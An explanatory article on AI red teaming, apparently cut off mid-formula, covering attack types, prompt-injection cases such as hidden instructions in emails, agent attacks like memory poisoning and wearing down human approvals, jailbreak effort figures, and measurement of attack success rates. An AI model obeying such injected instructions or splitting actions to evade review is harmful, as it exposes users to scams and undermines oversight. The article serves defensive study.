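# Red-teaming AI systems: how difficult the attacks are, how findings are fixed, and how attacks are detected

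## What AI red teaming is and the four lessons Google drew from it

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on behalf of the organisation that runs it, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Google and Microsoft both keep permanent teams for this work. Google described its team in July 2023 in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), which uses "red teaming" to mean "end-to-end adversarial simulation". A team plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario, and carries the attack through to learn what would happen and whether anyone would notice. The exercise also lets the people who defend the system, the blue team, practise their response.

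The term "red teaming" comes from American military simulations of the early 1960s, in which a blue team represented the United States and a red team the Soviet Union. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. AI developers then adopted it from that field.

In Help Net Security's interview *Google's AI Red Team* (2023), Daniel Fabian, who led the team, said that an exercise starts with a scenario that sets out who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The team draws on intelligence about real attackers and, because there was little of it for AI in 2023, on its own guesses about future targets. A realistic goal often takes more than one step, so the team combines attacks. In a fictional example Fabian gave, Google's conventional red team compromises an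 employee and gets into internal systems, and the AI specialists then use that access to tamper with a model.

Rules limit what the attackers may do. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, the red team attacks only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and manages, and it sets up synthetic accounts as targets so that it never touches real customer data. It also keeps a detailed log, which both teams use afterwards to compare what the red team did with what the blue team saw.

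### What red teaming is not

Much of what is called AI red teaming is narrower than this. Fabian and Crisp reserve the term "adversarial testing" for probing the individual parts of a system. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, that usually means looking for prompts that produce bad output. They expect the engineers who build a product to do this testing themselves, with red teaming as a supplement.

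The public learned the term "red teaming" in its narrow sense in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up for a "Generative AI Red Team" competition. They tried to get eight language models to misbehave, such as by giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected that this usage leaves out most of security, such as the theft of a model or of the data it can access, and cited Google's report as an example of the wider sense. Because the term is used in both senses, a company that announces it has red-teamed a model may have tried to steal customer data through the finished product, or it may have asked some people to type provocative prompts into a chat window.

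A penetration test is a commissioned, time-limited search for exploitable security flaws. In one definition under the *penetration testing* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, assessors work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. A penetration tester can do a good job without involving the defenders (the blue team), but under the glossary's *red team* entry, the attackers should also demonstrate what works for the blue team in a live environment.

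*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues for joining the two practices and proposes a test for when a red-team result should count as a security finding. A finding is a recorded weakness, together with the attack that exposed it and the effect the attack had. To meet the test, the testers must show a feasible way for an attacker to influence the system, and they must link the resulting behaviour to some harm to the system's intended function. A chatbot that an outsider can steer into leaking a file would pass, while one that only produces a strange sentence would not.

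Red teaming also differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that anyone can run against many models to compare their scores. Drawing on Microsoft's experience, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm and test the risks of one particular use. Automation has made this distinction less clear. Software can now run thousands of attacks against a model and report an attack success rate, here the share of attempts that reach their goal, which looks much like a benchmark score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such a rate is a valid measure of a system's safety.

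### Six kinds of attack

Fabian and Crisp list the six kinds of attack they consider most relevant and realistic for real adversaries. Most of their examples are invented.

- Prompt attacks place instructions in text that a model will read: a phisher adds white text on a white background to an email, telling an AI phishing filter to classify the message as legitimate.
- Training data extraction recovers what a model memorised: someone types "John Doe has been missing a lot of work lately" into an autocomplete tool that learned from private email, and hopes that the tool completes the story.
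- Backdoors make a model misbehave on a trigger: a student with access to an essay-grading model retrains it to give top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity".
- Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model: a man overlays a carefully computed pattern of noise on his photograph, and a website's matching software takes him for a celebrity.
- Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns from: an attacker buys expired web domains that once carried articles about a politician and fills them with praise, for the next round of training to pick up.
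- Exfiltration is theft of the model: an attacker tricks an engineer at a rival company with a phishing email, works through the network and copies the model file.

Fabian and Rosenblatt named the same six attacks in March 2026. They differ greatly in what the attacker needs. The student needs access to the model, and the thief needs a foothold inside a company. The phisher needs only an email account and, as Fabian and Crisp note, loses nothing if the hidden text has no effect.

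### Models, systems and injected instructions

Practitioners distinguish between model-level and system-level weaknesses. A model-level weakness is in the trained model itself, such as a tendency to follow instructions from the wrong person. A system-level weakness is in the software, permissions or data around the model, such as an outdated software library.

The two compound each other. Fabian and Crisp warned in 2023 that an attack that looks fairly benign against a model on its own can be catastrophic once the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. By 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt were making the stronger claim that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only when a company builds the model into a product and gives it the ability to act. An AI system that uses tools and takes actions, as well as producing text, is called an agent. Majumdar and colleagues complain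 that most AI red teaming still focuses on the model and neglects everything around it.

People often confuse two attacks made through text, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In NIST's (2025) taxonomy, a jailbreak is an attack in which the user words a request to get past the model's refusals and obtain output the developer has restricted. One common method is to ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Prompt injection instead aims to override instructions that somebody else gave the model.

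Prompt injection is direct when the user does it. Fabian and Crisp describe a grammar checker in which the developer's instructions and the student's sentence reach the model as one piece of text. A student who adds an instruction to ignore the previous ones and answer "correct" will have any sentence marked correct. In indirect prompt injection, a third party, who may have no access to the system, plants the instruction in something the model will later read, such as a web page or a document. NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed.

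The cause is the same in both cases. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with databases. A database engine distinguishes commands from stored values, and programmers can enforce the separation so that the engine never executes a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a single run of text, regardless of who wrote each part. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives the request and the hidden text as the same kind of material. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but David C argues that these measures add a distinction the technology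 does not inherently make.

### The email assistant

Bullwinkel and colleagues give a small example that illustrates most of the difficulties of AI red teaming. A scammer emails someone who uses an assistant built on a language model to summarise their email. The message contains a hidden instruction telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, they get the link, which appears to come from their own assistant. Clicking it might install malware on their computer or send private data to the scammer.

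This is indirect prompt injection, and it exploits weaknesses at both levels. The model follows instructions in a stranger's text, and the software around it passes it text the user cannot see, then displays whatever comes back. The damage also depends on what the assistant can do. If it only writes summaries, the attacker still needs the user to click. If it has tools, David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst the attacker could do with direct access to them.

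The example was hypothetical in January 2025, but that July, Figueroa's *Phishing For Gemini* (2025) reported that a researcher had done almost exactly this to Google's Gemini assistant. Invisible text in an email caused Gemini to add a false security warning to its summary, worded as though it came from Google. The email needed no link or attachment because the warning urged the reader to call a phone number. Google said it had updated its models to identify such manipulation and to block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). In October 2026, Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

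### Google's four lessons

Fabian and Crisp close their report with four lessons from the team's exercises. With their qualifications, they run as follows.

1. A conventional red team is a good place to begin, but attacks on AI systems "quickly become complex", and expertise in AI helps with them. Where feasible, security specialists and AI specialists should work together.
2. Addressing what a red team finds can be challenging, and some attacks may not have simple fixes.
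3. Against many attacks, traditional security controls, such as properly locking down systems and models, can significantly reduce the risk. This holds in particular for protecting the integrity of a model throughout its life, against data poisoning and backdoors.
4. Defenders can detect many attacks on AI systems in the same way as traditional attacks. Other problems, including prompt attacks and harmful content, may require several layers of security models. Checking and cleaning what goes into a model and what comes out of it remains sound practice.

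Google's blog post announcing the report left out the qualifications on the third and fourth lessons, which made its message more reassuring than the report's. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, kept both when he restated the lessons in an interview with Venables (2023), in *The Prompt*. The qualifications are important for the email assistant. The third lesson's strongest claim doesn't apply to it because nobody has poisoned or backdoored its model, and prompt attacks, the kind it faces, are an exception to the fourth lesson.

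Fabian and Crisp do not say how many exercises the team ran, what share of its findings were hard to fix, or how many of its attacks the blue team caught. They were also writing about their own company's work. Their lessons should therefore be treated as claims to be tested, but the wording makes that difficult. For example, almost no evidence could refute the statement that "some attacks may not have simple fixes". It would be more useful to know which attacks lack simple fixes, how many there are, and what defenders can still do about them.

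### After the attack succeeds

Most of the work in red teaming comes after an attack succeeds. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation has to track the issues it finds, rank them by risk, act on them and verify that the fixes do not cause new problems. They consider red teaming without these steps to be only for show.

Suppose a red team has made the email assistant show the scammer's link. Someone has to rate the finding by judging how likely and how harmful the attack is compared with the other problems awaiting repair. Someone also has to remediate it, which means fixing it or at least making the attack less likely to work or less damaging when it does. The red team then has to retest more than once, because the same message may fail once and work the next time. The blue team needs to know whether it would detect the same email from a real scammer. The organisation also has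 to report what it learned. Fabian told Help Net Security that at Google the results go to the detection and response teams, the owners of the targeted system and the company's leadership, and that the team applies the lessons to every other product that could benefit.

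## How difficult attacks on AI systems are compared with ordinary hacking

Google's first lesson was that attacks on AI systems "quickly become complex". But an attack can be simple in one way and complex in another. Someone with no technical training can send an email that misleads an assistant, and the engineers who built the assistant may still be unable to explain why that wording worked when a similar one failed. It is easier to test the lesson after splitting complexity into five parts:

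- expertise: what the attacker has to know about security, machine learning or the business they are attacking
- access: what they have to reach, from an email inbox to a full copy of the model
- steps: how many separate things have to go right in sequence
- attempts and computing: how often they have to try, or how much calculation they have to pay for
- explanation: how hard it is to work out afterwards why the attack succeeded

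The difficulty of explaining why an attack works mostly affects the defender, who has to fix a failure without knowing its cause. The other kinds of difficulty affect the attacker.

### Three attacks compared

For the email injection, an attacker needs only the victim's email address, a guess that the victim uses an AI assistant, and a way to hide a sentence in the email. If one message fails, the attacker can send another with almost no effort. The attack works because the model can't separate instructions from data, but that doesn't explain why one wording succeeds and another fails.

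A gradient-based attack uses the model's own internal calculations against it. A model is a long calculation governed by millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to the one the attacker wants. For the man who wants a website to take his photograph for a celebrity's, the loss measures how far the matching software is from answering with the celebrity's name. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, that gives how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then changes every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction lowers the loss:

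x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss, and ε is the size of the change to each pixel, which the attacker keeps too small for a person to notice. Changing one pixel this way has almost no effect on the model's output, but the attack changes many thousands of pixels and their effects add up. Stronger versions of the attack recompute the gradient and repeat the step many times.

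Text is harder to attack than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. To attack a language model, an attacker can use its gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, test the candidates, keep the best and repeat. The result is often a string that looks like gibberish but gets the model to comply when added to a forbidden request. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) calls such attacks open-box because they require the model's weights and architecture. A closed-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. But strings computed on one model sometimes work on others, so a closed-box attacker can still compute a string on a freely downloadable model and try it on a commercial one.

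A conventional server exploit uses a flaw in ordinary software, such as one in the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found in an AI product. The attacker scans a service to learn what software it runs, finds a flaw in that software, prepares an input that triggers it, and uses the resulting access to get further into the system. Discovering a new flaw in well-defended software takes great skill, but exploiting a known one on a server that nobody has updated may only take a published tool.

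| | Email injection | Gradient-based attack | Conventional server exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Low | High in machine learning, lower with ready-made code | Low for a known flaw, high for a new one |
| Access | The victim's email address | The weights of the target or of a similar model | A network connection to the server |
| Steps | One to mislead the assistant, more to do serious damage | One long calculation, then delivery | Usually several |
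| Attempts and computing | Perhaps many messages, each nearly free | Many runs of the model | Few, once the exploit works |
| Explanation | General cause known, success of a particular wording obscure | Calculation known, reason for the model's error obscure | Usually traceable to a particular mistake |

None of the three is hardest on every count. The last row shows the clearest difference between AI attacks and ordinary hacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that traditional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate. But when a prompt gets a harmful answer out of a model, the testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or what other prompts would have the same effect. However, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that closed-source programs and badly documented code can be black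 boxes too.

### Getting in is often easy

Academic research on attacking AI long focused on methods that use gradients. In the 2022 study *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined whether criminals used them too. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team manually reviewed 100 suspect web pages that had got past a model trained to recognise phishing. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping images, masking parts of them and stretching company logos. These tricks required expertise in phishing rather than machine learning.

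The sample contains only pages that got past one detector, so it shows which methods were good enough against that detector but not how well a gradient-based attack would have done. The detector was also much simpler than a modern assistant. The sample is still meaningful evidence of what attackers bother to do.

Microsoft's review covers more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, carried out between 2021 and October 2024 by the AI red team the company set up in 2018. Some of the products were bare models that customers reach over the internet, and others were complete applications such as assistants and plug-ins. The team first asks what harm could result from using the product, then works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. For each attack, it records the system, the person it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness they exploited and the impact. The team imitates both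 attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Its open-source software, PyRIT, generates variations on prompts, runs attacks in bulk and scores the responses, while people choose the targets and judge the difficult cases.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from this experience that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused requests for illegal help when the testers typed them, but it often complied when they laid the malicious instructions over an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on internet forums much more widely than computed strings do. This is partly because gradient methods take a lot of computing power and most commercial systems don't give outsiders the access these methods require. It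 is also because the model is usually only one component of a product, so an attacker may find an easier way in somewhere else.

The review gives the judgement of experienced testers and reports no trial that tested both kinds of attack on the same targets. The criminals' preference for simple methods could also change, because Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute it to the low cost of jailbreaking most models at the time. Once simple methods stop working, some attackers will have a reason to use better ones.

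A more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack. Large models can often read text in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, so an attacker can hide an instruction in it. A small model may not understand base64, which protects it from that attack. When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make a model easier to jailbreak.

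Software is also reducing the expertise that attackers need. Dheekonda and colleagues built a tool in which the tester describes a goal in ordinary language and an AI agent chooses, combines and runs the attacks, then writes up the results. It has more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. Their company, Dreadnode, used it to jailbreak Meta's Llama Scout model without anyone writing code, and says the tool cut weeks of work to hours. The company has an interest in that figure, and Llama Scout is a 2025 model. Still, anyone who can describe a goal can now use attack methods that once required a specialist's knowledge.

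### Complete attacks take several steps

Attackers usually make a model misbehave in order to reach some other goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe another operation, in which Microsoft's team wanted private user data. The testers first used prompts to learn which internal functions the system could call. They then planted instructions in content the system would read, so that it wrote a program using those functions, and ran the program to extract the data. They wrote all the prompts by hand and computed no gradients. The difficult part was understanding the product well enough to see how three modest weaknesses could combine.

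Microsoft has since gathered more evidence of this kind from agents. In April 2025 its red team published a classification of the ways agents fail, based largely on interviews and prediction. It revised the list in June 2026, after a year of attacking agents that were already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories:

- Supply chain compromise: a tool or template from a third party carries instructions, in ordinary language, that change how the agent behaves.
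- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task quietly redirect the agent towards a different end.
- Trust escalation between agents: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and a coordinating agent believes it.
- Visual attacks: an agent that operates a computer through the screen reads text that is too small for a person to see or that lies outside the visible area.
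- Session contamination: material introduced early in a long session biases what the agent does later.
- Plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the standard protocols that connect agents to tools, for example by having one server override the behaviour of another.
- Capability disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask permission.

Several of these attacks matter mainly because they make other attacks possible. Microsoft reports that many of its highest-impact attacks depended on first extracting details of how the system worked, and that testers could often get these details simply by asking. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing if the system is a plain chatbot, but if it is an agent, the attacker learns which tools there are to misuse.

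Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Many agents must ask a person before doing anything consequential. The testers wore people down with repeated requests, took advantage of agents that asked only some of the time, and divided harmful actions into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In several exercises, they used an outside message to cause a serious result, such as stolen data or movement into other systems, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

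Injected instructions remained the most reliable way to gain access. Testers often combined them with memory poisoning, in which the planted text gets the agent to store a false instruction and retrieve it in later sessions. For example, if a scammer's email poisoned an email assistant's memory on Monday, it could still affect a summary on Friday, even after the user had deleted the email. Each step may look normal, which is why Microsoft says that detecting such attacks requires analyzing the whole session.

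Microsoft showed that such attack chains work against products in use, but it describes how often they succeeded only as "high frequency" or "very high frequency". Without counts, the share of agents an attacker could take over this way is unknown.

Some attack chains also combine AI attacks with ordinary hacking. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and act for its user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control the agent remotely for a session and impersonate the user. The testers combined traditional software flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. A software flaw that would matter little by itself is more useful to an attacker when it helps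 them control an agent logged in to someone's accounts.

### Google's account in 2023 and in 2026

Daniel Fabian of Google, whose descriptions of the difficulty have varied over the years, told Help Net Security in 2023 that attacking machine-learning systems requires a deep and detailed understanding of the technology. He said it would be hard to find people who could both hack into systems and poison models, so Google paired specialists of each kind. He added that a conventional red team can usually start exploiting a suspected weakness immediately, while an AI exercise often requires research into how a theoretical attack would work in practice.

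By March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt were telling conventional red teams not to be intimidated by attacking AI. They write that it is closer to social engineering, which means manipulating people, than to the reproducible exploits of traditional security. Many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a PhD in computer science or mathematics. The most useful skill is thinking like an attacker, which most red teams can already do.

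The statements conflict mostly because they refer to different attacks. Fabian's example in 2023 was putting a backdoor into a model, which takes machine-learning knowledge and usually access to a company's internal systems. The 2026 article's example is prompt injection, though it also says that Google's AI red team has specialists for complex technical attacks and still works with the conventional team when an attack needs access to the internal network. The typical target changed between 2023 and 2026. Google now builds language models into products that read documents and take actions, and the obvious way to attack these products is with text written for the model to read.

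The claim that attacking AI systems requires deep understanding was already too strong as a generalization in 2023, when Google's own report included the example of a phisher who used white text on a white background. The first lesson is right that serious attacks are long and their causes obscure, but it overstates the expertise needed to start one.

The comparison with social engineering also helps explain why attacks on AI systems feel unfamiliar to people trained on software. A con artist makes many calls, expecting some to fail, and an attacker can likewise probe a model repeatedly to find where it starts behaving incorrectly. The analogy is limited because a person may grow suspicious after many attempts, while repeated attempts on a model go unnoticed unless someone has built a system to count them.

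### One discipline or two

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that the two should merge. Attackers take the easiest route, regardless of which department is responsible for it, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is not imitating a real attacker. If serious attacks combine both kinds of weakness, having two professions look for them separately seems wasteful.

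A review of published work compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. However, none of the AI papers reported planning before an exercise, scanning a network, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The review covers only published work, and company teams such as Google's and Microsoft's do more than the AI papers suggest.

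On this view, AI specialists have most to learn from cyber teams about method. Cyber teams start with a threat model, an explicit description of the attacker like the scenarios Google's team writes. Sinha and colleagues cite the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores easier ways to reach the same goal, such as finding the forbidden information with a web search. Cyber teams also agree rules of engagement with the organisation beforehand. Their tools are well maintained and work together, whereas much AI red-teaming software is research code that targets only the model.

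Cyber teams must adapt to systems that behave differently from one run to the next. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised testing under varied conditions, and methods for finding rare failures that do not come from one identifiable mistake. Cyber teams must also deal with harms that traditional security never covered. For exercises on mental health or weapons, they need psychologists or virologists to judge the results, and must protect their own testers from disturbing material.

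Opponents argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that applying cybersecurity practices to it would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing rapidly. They want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and reward schemes for finding them. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, and that earlier shifts to the internet, cloud services and connected devices did not require a new discipline.

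That reply is convincing about attacks but weaker about what happens afterwards, which is what separate disclosure centres are for. An organisation knows what to replace when a report identifies an outdated component, but it may not know what to change when the report describes a paragraph that persuades an AI system. The merger is also less suited to cases without an attacker, such as Microsoft's tests of how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Joint teams make sense wherever somebody is trying to break in, and the attack on ChatGPT Agent is an example of what they can find.

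### How the effort has changed

The best public measurements of how much effort jailbreaks take come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. AISI's testers look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later system required a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

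Both tests covered only requests that could help someone misuse biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The times are for specialists, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Success meant that the model complied, which doesn't show that a beginner could have used the answer. For work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI's testers help that criminals lack: versions of its models with some guardrails removed, access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and the option of having some protections switched off. Where testers have such advantages, the time they take understates how long an outsider would need.

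A single figure also hides wide variation between subjects and types of model. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) put the time needed to break a model's safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. That gap is nearly as large as the improvement over six months. AISI's explanation is that companies build some monitors for one subject only, and that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Davies also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can remove the trained refusals or turn off the monitors.

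Money and attention explain these differences in robustness better than the models' capability does. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable systems can even be easier to attack, for example when the attacker and the model communicate in a code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

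AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to that report, and later results suggest that even the strongest defences are still vulnerable. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can find jailbreaks, hours of expert labour are no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a model released later that year, recorded that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

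*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published that July by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A different group of testers had broken GPT-5.6 in every round before its launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, along with the two groups' different methods and access. When a model withstands testing, the result shows only that those particular testers could not break it with the budget they had.

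Whether a model has been jailbroken can depend on the definition. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with prompts shortly after Anthropic released it in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Some people might count a single forbidden answer as a jailbreak, but AISI's standard requires a method that works across many requests.

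These jailbreak figures don't apply directly to the email assistant, because its user is the victim, not the attacker. For injected instructions, the number of attempts is a better measure of difficulty than expert time. An attack with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and about an 87% chance in 100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 selected attacks that hid instructions in material an agent would read. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

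That is a large improvement in a few months. However, the attacks came from competitions held early in 2026, before Astra's release in September, so nobody had designed them against Astra. OpenAI had also trained the model against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. A scammer who adapts to the new model might succeed more than 8.5% of the time, and one who sends a million emails could profit from a much lower success rate.

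Ordinary hacking is getting easier, largely because AI can do more of it. In December 2025 AISI found that models had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a long series of actions. A year later OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's most difficult range, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). In its own tests OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an operating system configured to resist attack. Within 12 hours the model had found several previously unknown flaws and built a working exploit that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine. When the security laboratory Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

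## Rating a finding and deciding who fixes it

A successful attack helps the people who run a system only if they can repeat it, judge how bad it is and work out what to change. Microsoft's red team records each attack in a fixed format that covers the system, the actor the team is imitating, the attack methods, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the methods at three levels. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a way of carrying out that stage, such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the list of steps for reproducing the attack. Where possible, the team takes its names for tactics and techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

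A record for the email assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email, tested as a complete product |
| Actor | A scammer who knows the user's address and has no other access |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Procedure | Write an email with a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and output a link; send it; ask the assistant for a summary; check whether the link appears |
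| Weakness | The model doesn't reliably separate instructions from the text of an email; the software gives it invisible text and displays whatever link it returns |
| Impact | The user clicks, and the link installs malware or sends private data to the scammer |

An attack may exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need several repairs. The weakness field is therefore the most useful one to an engineer, but AI findings tend to be vague there. When Microsoft's team broke into a video-processing product, it could record the weakness as CWE-918, a known flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The engineers updated the faulty component and isolated it from the network. For the VLM (a model that reads both images and text) that obeyed forbidden requests laid over an image, the entry was "Insufficient VLM safety training". From that entry, an engineer can tell which department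 should probably deal with the problem, but not what to change.

The actor can also be an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to provoke it.

### One success is not enough

A single success proves that an attack can work, but not how often it would work again or why. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that when the result is offensive or dangerous content, people may disagree about whether it was harmful.

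Disagreement about harm can invalidate a finding. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examined ten test prompts that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, but seven were borderline and two were harmless. Another prompt on the earlier study's list of harmful requests asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, and answering it is not a failure. People would more easily agree that a malicious link in an email summary is harmful, but they could dispute whether a summary that only flatters the sender is.

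How often an attack succeeds is easier to measure, because testers can repeat it. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Suppose the scammer's email misleads the assistant with probability p on each attempt. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

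1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 98% in 392. A tester who tries this email ten times will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a scammer who sends it to a thousand people will almost certainly mislead at least one person's assistant.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises. The researchers who ran it reported that their own jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of forbidden requests, against 31% for a well-known gradient-based method. But they collected 392 responses to each request with their own method, counting the request as a success if the most harmful-looking response qualified, and only one response per request with the gradient-based method.

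The critics tested how much repetition can achieve without a jailbreak. They gave an older model, Llama 2, 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repeated attempts accounted for much of the success credited to the jailbreak method. An attack success rate means little unless the testers also state how many attempts they allowed.

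The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. This is wrong if the developers have set the model to always choose its most probable answer, because the same email will then tend to produce the same summary, and the attacker has to change the wording to get a new chance. It is also wrong if someone notices the first few attempts and blocks the sender.

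### What an average can hide

A red team might try an injection in 100 scenarios that differ in the language and layout of the email and in what the user asks for, and report an average success rate of 0.05% per attempt. The attack could work 0.05% of the time in every scenario, or 5% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 99.

In the first case, an attacker who makes 100 attempts in any one scenario has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is more than 99% in the weak scenario. If the attacker doesn't know which scenario is weak and spreads a million emails evenly across all of them, about 500 assistants would be misled in either case. Sending all million emails in the weak scenario would mislead about 50,000. Defenders also have less to investigate when a flaw is confined to, say, emails in one language.

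*Comparison requires valid measurement* reports a real case in which an average hid a change of this kind. The researchers varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers and tried each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at every setting. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once kept rising with the randomness, because requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one, and many of them succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

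One remedy is to measure each attack's success rate separately. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes doing this by running every generated attack many times, each time in a fresh conversation. It argues that attackers have limited time and money, so an attack that works reliably is worth more to them than one that worked once.

Repetition can't correct mistakes in the scoring. Testers who run thousands of attempts usually leave it to a program, often another language model, to judge which ones succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the rate they can expect to measure is

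TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

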